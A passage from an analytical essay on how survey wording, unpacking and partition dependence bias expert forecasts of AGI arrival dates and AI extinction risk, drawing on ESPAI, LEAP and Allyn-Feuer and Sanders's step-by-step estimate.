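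Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did estimate each step's probability assuming that the steps it depends on had succeeded. They expect a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and say their estimate for that step would otherwise have been much lower. They also think some obstacles grow as AGI approaches, because governments would be more likely to regulate and go to war over a technology that threatened people's jobs and the governments' own power.

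The reply is right in principle, but conditional estimates are hard to make. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a purely hypothetical success. To estimate the chance of cheap robots, for example, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AGI already exists, learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, and then estimate how quickly robots could be designed there. A forecaster who keeps picturing the robots of 2023 will give too low an estimate. This failure to imagine the conditions makes early AGI seem too unlikely, as the rival claim about imagination predicts.

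Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives too low an answer if AGI could arrive without some of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this by choosing generic steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm. They acknowledge one opinionated assumption, that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on transistors made in expensive factories, and they defend it at length.

However, strength in one generic step can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and a more capable AI could do more with mediocre robots. Suppose success depends on the total of five independent scores, each equally likely to be above or below zero by any given amount. The total has a 50% chance of being above zero, but the chance that all five scores are above zero is only 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some trade-offs by combining software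 and hardware in their cost estimate and considering a wide range of chip requirements. Their multiplication leaves less room for trade-offs between other steps, such as the learning methods and the robots.

The list is also uneven, with five entries for outside events or decisions that could delay AGI but none for ones that could speed it up, such as a government's decision to spend heavily on AI during a war. Forecasters could include such help in their estimates for other steps, but they may forget to.

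**Numbers near 100%.** People often think moderate probabilities are more reasonable than extreme ones. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that an argument made of moderate numbers can therefore sound convincing while greatly underestimating the final probability. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 60%. A cautious forecaster who lowers each step to 85% gets about 20%.

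Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used high numbers, including 90% twice and 95% once, and they invite readers to substitute their own. They predict that readers will struggle to get above 10%, because that seems to require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". Their critics would say that this feeling causes the error. Readers who share it will also get a low total, so their agreement is weak evidence that the total is right.

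Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still valid. By the conjunction rule, a chain is no more probable than its least probable step, so anyone who accepts 16% for the step about the cost of AGI can't give the whole chain more than 16%. People may also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all, which *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* discusses. Readers of a scenario with twenty plausible steps make that mistake if they judge the whole story to be as plausible as each step.

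A list of alternatives can instead make an estimate too high. If a forecaster names ten independent routes to an outcome and gives each 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the right figure for each route was 3%, the total should have been 26%. An error of seven percentage points per route is easy to miss, much like the noise that may inflate totals in unpacking experiments.

If any one requirement for AGI by 2043 fails, AGI arrives later or never, so a list of requirements for early AGI is also a list of reasons it could be late. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table therefore splits late arrival into ten possible causes but leaves early arrival as a single possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues advise against this kind of imbalance.

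Differences in what counts as AGI explain only part of the gap between the essay and the AI Futures Project. Leaving out robots raises the essay's total from 0.4% to 0.7%. The probabilities of its first two steps, the algorithms and a fast way to learn, multiply to 24% by 2043, before considering cost or scale. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to become substantially more likely after 2043, so their estimate is more about when AGI will arrive than whether it is possible.

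### Extinction with and without loss of control

ESPAI provides a test of the conjunction rule on AI researchers, although its questions are about extinction, not dates. Each respondent received one of three questions at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The third repeated the first question's wording but added "within the next 100 years".

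The two added conditions make the questions narrower. The general wording covers people losing control of AI as well as people using AI under their full control to destroy one another. It also covers a catastrophe 200 years from now. Answers to both narrower questions should therefore be no higher than answers to the general one. These are the results from 2023.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
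|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about losing control drew the higher median, 10% against 5%, contrary to the conjunction rule. The medians were the same in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests two explanations. The difference could be noise, because different people answered each question, or it could come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging an event by how well it matches a typical picture. Many people probably picture losing control of a powerful machine when they think of an AI catastrophe.

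The medians exaggerate the difference. Most people answer in round numbers, and Grace (2022) notes that the median lies close to the divide between 5% and 10%. In the 2023 results that Grace and colleagues report, the shares of respondents who gave at least 10% differ by only four percentage points, but one share is above 50% and the other below, so one median is twice the other.

Noise is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The mean was also higher for the question about control in both years, by 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 points in 2023. With samples as large as 2023's, random assignment alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. The 2022 samples had only 149 and 162 people, so their difference could more easily be due to chance.

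The question with the time limit had a lower mean and a smaller share of high answers than the general wording, as the rule requires, so respondents were not raising their estimates simply because a question had extra words. A deadline only removes possibilities, whereas "inability to control" also gives a reason for the catastrophe, as the invasion of Poland did for the break in relations. A conjunction effect would produce this pattern.

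Respondents may also have given these answers because they interpreted the question differently. Some may have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated how likely it was to end in extinction. That conditional probability can be higher than the probability of extinction from all causes, so their answers would be consistent with the rules of probability. Others may have thought that people who can't control AI are already close to being disempowered, and so answered mainly about disempowerment. The survey results aren't enough to distinguish these interpretations from a true conjunction effect. In a follow-up, researchers could ask the same people both questions and have them explain any higher number they gave for losing control.

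The inconsistency matters for how people use the survey. AI Impacts argues that the three questions together show that the median researcher puts the general risk at 5% or more, because the risk from one cause or within one century can't exceed the total. Applying the same reasoning to the question about control would put the general risk at 10% or more, but the researchers asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%.

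## Tasks, occupations and the effect of listing the hard parts

The wording of ESPAI's extinction questions changed the median answer by five percentage points, but the wording of its questions about human-level AI changed the date by 69 years. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI, which is about tasks, and 2116 for FAOL, which is about occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and write that they do not know what accounts for it.

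### Three surveys with the same gap

The 2016 and 2022 rounds produced the same pattern.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Respondents | 50% chance of FAOL | Respondents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 259 | 2138 | 97 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 461 | 2164 | 202 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2116 | 774 | 69 years |

The latest of these forecasts is from October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Between 2016 and 2023 the forecast HLMI date moved by 14 years, so the choice of question made about five times as much difference as seven years of progress in AI. Each respondent got one of the two questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups.

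The exact year 2116 is not very reliable. Half of the FAOL respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, and their median answer for 50 years was 10%. The year their curves cross 50% therefore depends heavily on the type of curve the researchers chose. When AI Impacts reran the original method, the combined FAOL curve didn't reach 80% until 2843.

The gap itself doesn't depend on curves, because it also appears in the raw median answers from 2023.

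| Median answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. AI Impacts checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported the HLMI result, the FAOL result, or both. Six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

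### What respondents answered first

FAOL respondents reached the question in three steps.

1. They forecast when each of four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
2. They named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last, and forecast a date for that too.
3. They forecast when all occupations would be fully automatable.

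Each forecast took three numbers, so respondents had given fifteen numbers about particular jobs before they reached the FAOL question. In 2023 the occupations they expected to be automated last were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many AI researchers evidently thought work close to their own would take longest to automate.

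The HLMI question listed no occupations, and it included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which the FAOL question lacked. HLMI respondents did see some examples, since everyone in the survey estimated when AI would be able to do four narrower tasks from a set of 39. But these were tasks such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, and in the combined forecasts, all but six of the 39 had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

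### The hard jobs behind "every task"

One explanation is unpacking. People who read a general description like "every task" may think of a few typical tasks and forget about surgery. The FAOL question makes them think about surgery and then look for something harder still. If this is right, people should sometimes give a later date for one hard job than other people give for "every task".

In the 2023 forecasts that Grace and colleagues report, the 50% dates for automating the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher both came after the 50% date for HLMI. HLMI requires machines to master every task, including a surgeon's, so it can't arrive before machines can do a surgeon's work. The combined forecasts therefore can't all be right, although no individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

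Another result suggests that HLMI respondents had typical tasks in mind. The survey asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line, and the median area reached human level in 19 years. The HLMI forecast was 24 years away, only slightly later than a typical area. But HLMI has to wait for the slowest area, and by this calculation half of the areas would take longer than 19 years. (Most respondents also said that progress had sped up, so the straight lines probably give dates that are too late.)

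### How lists change estimates of duration

People often underestimate how long everyday tasks will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer, an error called the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* that people base predictions on a plan of how the work will go and neglect their own past delays. Participants underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, so staff at an AI company may be more prone to the error than outsiders.

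*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) distinguishes the time a person spends working on a task from the date they finish it. People underestimate the finish date more, because it also depends on interruptions and competing work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of a finish date. AGI could arrive late because funding ran out, even if the research took no more working time than expected.

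In 2004, the psychologists Kruger and Evans tested whether listing a task's parts reduces the error. They asked some people how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Others first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for, and gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans used support theory to explain this, arguing that the list reminds people of parts they would have missed.

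Later results are mixed. Wiese and colleagues cite two studies from 1997 in which similar methods didn't help, and Huang's *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (2021) found no benefit when online workers unpacked a to-do list. Two other results suggest that the effect should be weak for AGI. Across five studies, Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* found that unpacking lengthens estimates less for distant tasks, because people think about their steps only in the abstract. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance. Much of the uncertainty about AGI comes instead from not knowing what it requires.

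The effect also depends on which parts are listed. In the formatting experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, mentioning a slow step lengthened estimates and mentioning quick steps shortened them. When 125 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date, mentioning typical steps (showering or getting dressed) made no reliable difference. By analogy, asking forecasters when surgery will be automated should lead them to give later dates for full automation, but asking about retail sales might not.

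Lists can remind people of missing parts, but they can also change how much time people allow for each part. In the earlier version of the date experiment, students who read about a step at the end of the preparations gave shorter estimates than those who got the plain question. When Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked what activities they had thought of, these students listed at least as many as the others, but they had allowed less time for each one, 8.7 minutes on average instead of 12.9. The reverse could happen in ESPAI, where someone who has just decided that surgery will take fifty years may allow more time for every other job.

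ESPAI respondents also think about the end of the process before they estimate when the whole process will finish, and the date experiment suggests that this should shorten their estimates. But in four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned a task backwards from its completion predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards. In the first, 232 students planned their preparations for an evening date in half-hour slots, some of them working back from 8 p.m. to 2 p.m. The backward planners had to work through every step, while the students who read about a final step had only a hint. Naming the last job to be automated takes more thought than reading a hint but much less than making a full plan.

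These effects are small compared with the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in ESPAI. Listing the slow step in the formatting task multiplied the average estimate by 1.5. The same increase would move the 2023 HLMI forecast from 24 years away to 36, or 2059. The FAOL forecast was 93 years away, almost four times as far as HLMI. The comparison is rough because ESPAI respondents had to search for the hardest job of all, which may have a much larger effect than reading about phonetic symbols. If it doesn't, unpacking accounts for only a small part of the gap.

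### Steps delay an event and routes bring it closer

A list of jobs makes full automation seem further away, and so less probable by any given year, because every job on the list would have to be automated. By contrast, listing the ways an event could happen usually raises its judged probability, since only one of them needs to occur.

Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master retail sales in 2035, surgery in 2055 and AI research in 2060. The forecast for full automation is then 2060, the latest of the three dates. If the forecaster had thought only of retail sales, it would have been 2035. Adding a job to the list can make the date later but not earlier.

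Now suppose the same forecaster considers different routes to AGI, and expects enlarging today's models to get there in 2060, a better training method in 2050 and a simulation of the brain in 2090. The forecast for AGI is then 2050, the earliest of the three dates. Thinking of a fourth route could make that forecast earlier but not later.

The same holds when the dates are uncertain. For any year *t*,

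P(every job is automatable by *t*) ≤ the lowest probability for any single job

P(at least one route succeeds by *t*) ≥ the highest probability for any single route

If surgery and AI research each have a 50% chance of being automatable by 2055, and the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that both will be. A careful forecaster's 50% date for full automation can therefore be later than the 50% date for any single job, so some gap between the AI researcher and FAOL dates is not an error. But the same reasoning applies to HLMI, which has at least as many parts.

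A list of hard jobs therefore unpacks late arrival, as does the list of requirements in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay, whereas a list of routes to AGI unpacks early arrival.

AI research is one of the jobs that machines must master, but machines that had mastered it could also speed up the automation of everything else. The AI Futures Project mainly emphasizes this second role, which is one reason its dates are so early. ESPAI presents AI research as one more occupation, next to truck driving, and asks respondents for its automation date just before asking them to think of a job that will take especially long to automate.

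### Earlier answers, other readings and disruption

A respondent who has said that the last job will be automated in 2090 can't sensibly say that FAOL will arrive in 2070. People who want to be consistent may also make each date comfortably later than the one before. On this account, respondents give later dates for FAOL because they have already committed to dates for jobs, whether or not they thought hard about those jobs.

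Remembering an earlier number could have a similar effect, even if respondents weren't trying to be consistent. Thomas, Handley and Newstead found in *The role of prior task experience in temporal misestimation* that people who had just done a long task overestimated how long a shorter, similar one would take. FAOL respondents had just estimated when a job chosen for being hard to automate would be automated. HLMI respondents may have been thinking of the much earlier dates for automating laundry and history essays.

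Changes between surveys fit this explanation. From 2022 to 2023, the 50% date for the job that respondents named themselves moved about 32 years earlier, and the FAOL date about 38 years earlier, among those who answered with a number of years. Both figures are averages that leave out extreme answers, and both have wide margins of error. The HLMI date moved only about 12 years earlier. FAOL and the last job would move together if people worked out one from the other, but anyone reasoning correctly would do that too. The wish to be consistent also can't easily explain the surgeon's date, which came after HLMI even though respondents had dated at most three other jobs by then.

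Respondents may also understand the two questions differently. A "task" can sound like something short with clear instructions, such as transcribing a recording, while an occupation includes deciding what needs doing, dealing with people and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. "Full automation of labor" might suggest that machines have taken every job, although both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption.

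A split in the FAOL answers gives this explanation some support. AI Impacts found that respondents' fitted probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The HLMI answers are not split so strongly. Two readings of the same question could produce the clusters, but so could a real disagreement about how long it will take to automate the hardest job. Few people think that job will never be automated. The survey recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the average answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about one million years, so at most about 1% of those respondents can have written "never".

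The instruction about science could matter too, since only FAOL respondents were free to count wars or economic collapse as reasons for delay. But the disruption would have to be very likely. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, and that of FAOL was 12.3%. If a disruption always prevented FAOL within that time and nothing else separated the two questions, then

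12.3% = 34.7% × P(no disruption)

so the chance of a disruption would be about 65%. Using the medians, 30% and 2%, it would be 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do give a chance of about 62% that regulation, war or another setback derails progress before 2043, so the lower figure is not absurd. It is hard to believe that hundreds of AI researchers shared that view and applied it to a question that never mentioned disruption. The instruction probably accounts for some of the gap, but not most of it.

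### An experiment to separate the explanations

ESPAI can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the list, because the questions that use the word "occupation" always include the list of jobs and never include the instruction about science. A new survey could vary the wording and the list independently and give everyone the same instruction. Two groups would estimate when HLMI will arrive, one of them after estimating dates for the five jobs. Two more groups would do the same for FAOL. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, and a sample of that size would allow 622 people in each group.

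| Main cause of the gap | HLMI, no list | HLMI after list | FAOL, no list | FAOL after list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking or consistency | Early | Late | Early | Late |
| Different readings | Early | Early | Late | Late |
| Assumption about disruption | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Several causes may contribute, in which case the dates would fall between these patterns. The researchers could distinguish unpacking from consistency by having another group read about the jobs without dating them. If unpacking is the cause, these people should still give late dates for full automation. If consistency is the cause, reading about the jobs should change their dates little, because they would have no earlier answers to match. Another group could date only easy jobs. If people concentrate on whatever the list names, as Hadjichristidis and colleagues' results suggest, this group should give earlier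 dates than people who saw no list. The researchers could measure the effect of disruption directly by randomly including or omitting the instruction about science.

The outcome would matter for the claim about late arrival. If the list caused most of the gap, that would suggest that respondents neglected the hardest work when they gave the widely quoted HLMI dates, although the list might also lead people to give that work too much weight. If the wording caused it, respondents were forecasting two different events, and the gap would be little evidence about imagination.

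Existing data could give a partial answer sooner. The survey assigned the 39 narrower tasks at random, so an analyst could check whether people assigned harder tasks also gave later dates for HLMI. This would work only for respondents who saw the tasks before the HLMI question. Most of the tasks were also fairly easy, so even a strong effect of listing might be hard to detect.

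## How the answer options shape the forecast

The occupations in ESPAI's FAOL questions gave respondents something to think about, but answer options can change a forecast even if they contain only dates. When a survey divides the future into periods, people tend to spread their probability too evenly across them, so the forecast depends partly on which periods the survey's designers chose. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

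### The pull towards equal shares

According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005), people typically begin by giving every option the same probability, so each starts at 25% if there are four options and 10% if there are ten. They then adjust for what they know, but not by enough.

A question can have this effect without listing any options. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had earlier studied questions such as how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two options, yes and no, and so a starting point of 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven options and a starting point of 1/7. Both questions are about the same event, but people's answers leaned towards whichever starting point the wording suggested. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability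 assessments with partitioned framing*, describes how Ding and Feldman repeated several of these studies with 603 people in the United States. Most of the problems showed partition dependence again, but more weakly. Of eleven effects, one was consistent with the original size, seven were smaller, and at least two could have been zero.

In one of the five studies by Fox and Clemen, MBA students estimated the probability that Wharton would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Students who had six options (Wharton, four other named schools and "none of the above") gave Wharton a median of 30%. Students who had only two options, Wharton and everything else, gave it a median of 60%, even though the second option named the same four schools. Both groups read the same names, so being reminded of Wharton's rivals can't explain the first group's lower estimate.

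Fox and Clemen argue that the usual explanations of the fault-tree results can't fully account for what they found. An AGI forecaster may also give the years after 2100 too much or too little probability because of how many other options the survey offers, even if the forecaster needs no reminder that those years exist.

Two of the five studies found less partition dependence among people who knew more about the subject. However, the last study found it in leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) lists other groups that have shown it, including attorneys, professional forecasters and options traders. The traders made consistent choices when they knew the odds, and showed partition dependence only when they had to judge the odds themselves.

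The effect also persists when people have money at stake and time to practice. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues ran an eight-week experimental market in which students traded claims on sports results. Some students could buy a single claim that a basketball team would win between 4 and 11 playoff games. Others could buy one claim for 4 to 7 wins and another for 8 to 11. The two claims together cost more than the single one throughout the eight weeks, even though the researchers had told each group how they had divided the claims for the others.

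### A formula for the pull

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) models the effect for quantities that can take any value in a range, as a date can. In the model, people report a mixture of what they believe and an equal share for every option. If there are *n* options and *k* is the weight a person puts on their own belief,

reported probability = *k* × belief + (1 − *k*) × 1/*n*

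Someone with *k* = 1 reports exactly what they believe, and someone with *k* = 0 gives every option the same probability. Suppose a forecaster with *k* = 0.7 believes there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, a 30% chance between 2036 and 2060, and a 20% chance of later or never.

| Options in the survey | By 2035 | 2036 to 2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| (What the forecaster believes) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
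| These three | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| Five, with "later or never" split into three | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Five, with "by 2035" split into three | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Splitting the late option raises its total from 24% to 32%, as the unpacking effect would. But if the forecaster were neglecting the undivided "later or never" option, it should get less than the 20% they believe it deserves. The first two rows show that it gets more, because partition dependence pulls estimates toward an equal share, which here is a third. Partition dependence lowers an option's probability only if the forecaster believes the option is likelier than an equal share.

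LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that their panel will not recognise AGI before 2100. If they treated this as a yes-or-no question, the pull toward equal shares would have raised their answer toward 50%. A reported 20% would then reflect an underlying belief of about 17% if *k* = 0.9, or about 7% if *k* = 0.7. Partition dependence therefore suggests that 20% may be too high, although unpacking suggests that it may be too low. Nobody has measured *k* for these experts, and the correction for partition dependence is small if their knowledge of AI largely protects them from it.

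The formula also suggests a way to estimate *k*. If the forecaster in the table answers two separate yes-or-no questions, the formula gives 50% for AGI by 2035 and 71% for AGI by 2060. Both answers include 15 points from the equal share, so subtracting the first from the second removes those points and leaves 21 for the period between the two dates, which is 0.7 times the forecaster's belief of 30%. The forecaster says 31% when the same period is one of three options. The extra ten points are (1 − *k*)/3, so *k* must be 0.7. Clemen and Ulu propose a correction based on this property, which they call interior additivity, and report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. The subtraction works only for periods with a date at each end, so an analyst has to know *k* before correcting the forecast for "after 2060 or never."

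Correcting forecasts this way assumes that *k* stays the same from one list to another, and it may not. No single belief and weight can produce both the 30% and the 60% that students gave Wharton, because the belief would have to be 150%. Suleymanov uses a different formula, in which people raise each belief to a power λ and then rescale the results to sum to 100%:

reported probability of option *i* = belief(*i*)^λ / (sum of belief^λ over all options)

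When λ is between 0 and 1, the second formula also pulls answers towards equal shares, but it can raise very unlikely options much less. Suppose a forecaster thinks one of five options has a 1% chance and the other four are equally likely. The first formula, with *k* = 0.7, raises the 1% to 6.7%, while the second, with λ = 0.7, raises it to only about 2.6%. The probability given to an option such as "never" could therefore be greatly or only slightly inflated, depending on which formula is closer to the truth.

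When Suleymanov fitted the second formula to answers from a coin-flipping experiment, a single λ improved the overall fit. For some ways of grouping the outcomes, though, assuming no pull worked better, so Suleymanov lets λ vary with the options. A person may be confident about a broad range but much less sure how to divide it. An AGI forecaster, for example, may feel fairly sure that AGI will arrive by 2060 but have no idea how to divide the remaining probability between 2061–2100, the next century and never. Equal shares would then influence the late options most.

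### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI's two question formats produce different dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed-years questions and 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed-probabilities questions. Fixed-years questions also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The widely quoted date of 2047 combines the two formats.

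The same gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The median answer reached a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format, but only at 40 years in the fixed-years format.

The job of retail salesperson is another example. The median respondent to the fixed-years question gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. According to AI Impacts, only about 15% of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave one that late. The fixed-years median for 2073 was 90%, while more than 85% of the other group gave an earlier year for a 90% chance.

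Partition dependence is an obvious possible explanation, because the fixed-years questions about HLMI divide the future at 10, 20 and 40 years. This makes four periods, counting "later or never" as one, and equal shares would give each 25%. The next table compares these equal shares with the median answers. It uses straight-line interpolation between the fixed-probabilities medians, which are 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years.

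| HLMI arrives | Fixed-years answers | Fixed-probabilities answers | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 23% | 25% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 20% | 27% | 25% |
| In 20 to 40 years | 20% | 27% | 25% |
| Later or never | 50% | 23% | 25% |

The pull towards equal shares can't explain this gap. If the fixed-probabilities answers show what researchers believe, they give "later or never" about a 23% chance, and a pull towards an equal share could raise that to 25% at most. The fixed-years respondents gave it 50%. If their answers include a pull towards 25%, their beliefs are even further from the other group's. With *k* = 0.7, respondents who report 50% for "later or never" believe it has a 61% chance.

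Respondents might instead treat each fixed-years question as a separate yes-or-no choice, with 50% for each answer. Starting from the fixed-probabilities answers, this would raise the chance of HLMI within 10 years from 23% towards 50%, leave the chance within 20 years at 50%, and lower the chance within 40 years from 77%. Only the 40-year change matches the direction of the observed difference. The actual fixed-years answers for 10 and 20 years were 10% and 30%, both further from 50% than the fixed-probabilities answers.

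Neglect of the residual doesn't explain the difference between formats either. Fixed-years questions never mention "later or never", so neglect would lead respondents to give it too little probability, but they gave it more than twice as much as respondents in the fixed-probabilities format did. The FAOL answers show the same pattern. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years, while the fixed-probabilities medians imply about 23%. A tendency to divide probability equally among the possible outcomes would have raised the fixed-years figure, to as much as 75%.

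Neither effect, then, predicts the direction of the gap, so the cause must be something else. One possible cause is that asking in how many years HLMI will have a 90% chance assumes that the chance will reach 90%. Koehler's account of confidence suggests that people who assume an outcome for the sake of a question become more confident in it. The average answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years, so, by the same reasoning as for FAOL, at most about one respondent in 200 can have rejected the assumption by writing "never". By contrast, a fixed-years respondent who doubts that HLMI is possible can give low probabilities.

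This fits the direction of the gap, but it should affect the 90% date much more than the 10% date. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will never arrive can easily name a year by which it has a 10% chance of arriving. Yet the 10% dates already differ by a factor of two, at 5 years in one format and 10 years in the other.

People may also write numbers that are too low in both formats, which would make the HLMI forecast too early when they give years and too late when they give probabilities. Earlier answers could add to this effect. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) model each answer in online expert surveys as a mixture of the person's belief, partition dependence and their answers to previous questions. A respondent who writes 10% for the first date may give lower probabilities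 for the next two dates, and one who writes 5 years for the first probability may give fewer years for the later ones.

A survey could test this explanation by asking some people how likely it is that HLMI will *not* exist in 20 years. If people tend to write low numbers, this wording should produce earlier forecasts, because a low number would mean that HLMI is likely to exist by then. Under support theory, the answers to the two wordings should sum to 100%, so the wording shouldn't affect the forecast.

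The gap between formats doesn't always appear. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI will be able to perceive and feel from its own point of view. They gave some people fixed dates and others fixed probabilities, and found no significant difference between the formats in when people thought the chance of such AI would reach 50%.

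But two formats that agree on the median can still differ about late arrival. When given fixed dates, the median researcher put the chance at 70% by 2100, which leaves 30% for later or never. That is three times as much as when researchers had to name years, where the median researcher reached 90% in 2100. The public gave a 60% chance by 2100 with fixed dates, but reached 90% in 2075 when naming years. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who had to name years could not choose "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

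For HLMI, the choice of format changes both the median and the tail. The probability that AI researchers give to HLMI arriving more than 40 years after 2023 is 50% in one half of the sample and about 23% in the other. Neither figure can be checked against an outcome yet, but the 50% at least comes from people who were asked about that date, while the 23% is a linear interpolation between two answers about other dates.

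### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

One question in LEAP's first survey used scenarios instead of dates as its options. The scenarios described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as "best matching" what had happened. They covered what AI could do reliably and for no more than a human professional would cost, whether or not anyone was using it.

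In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely finds new ways to solve difficult problems. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and book a family holiday. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between them.

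The average expert's answer was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. No option described a world in which AI hardly improves after 2025.

In a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard criticised this omission. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario close to AGI and argued that it could serve as an anchor, making substantial progress look like the minimum to expect. In Bouchard's view, the lowest option should have described stagnation or modest improvements. As evidence that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect general household robots until mid-2032.

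One of the LEAP report's authors, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, said that a panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it as the best match of the three. The author argued that adding scenarios would make the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The question was also not meant to capture extreme possibilities, which other LEAP questions cover better. The author reported that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, so any description of little progress would seem like too much to some readers and too little to others.

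The wording "best matching" makes it clear which option a panelist who expects stagnation should choose, but it doesn't remove the anchor. If people trust a survey's designers to cover the reasonable possibilities, as Russo and Kolzow suggested for fault trees, they can infer from the three scenarios that stagnation isn't a reasonable possibility. Panelists who expect stagnation are also the most likely to expect AGI late, and the question groups them with people who expect steady improvement.

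Adding a stagnation option could change the answers even without an anchor. Suppose, for example, that panelists treat their answers like probabilities and that *k* = 0.7. An equal share falls from 33% with three scenarios to 25% with four. If some of the people who chose slow progress actually believed in stagnation, the total for slow and stagnant progress would rise from 28% to 33%, while rapid progress would fall from 23% to 20.5%. Adding a fourth scenario beyond "rapid" instead would shift the answers toward faster progress.

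Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, doubted on the forum that the effect was large. Panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them evidently did not see it as a very high bar. Bouchard replied that someone could dismiss the problem this way whatever the result. If panelists had given that scenario 95%, a defender could have said they had seen through the wording. Bouchard is right that one set of answers can't show how a different question would have changed them. Tereick also accepted that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

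Later progress counts against Bouchard's view of how demanding the slow scenario was. Todd compared forecasts with that progress and found that almost every group had expected too little. But even realistic scenarios could influence the answers. To measure that influence, researchers would have to randomly assign panelists different sets of scenarios, for example with and without stagnation. The published result came from one set, so the size of any bias is unknown. The LEAP author wrote that the survey was already testing framing effects and that the institute would publish more on them.

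### Shares of votes and probabilities

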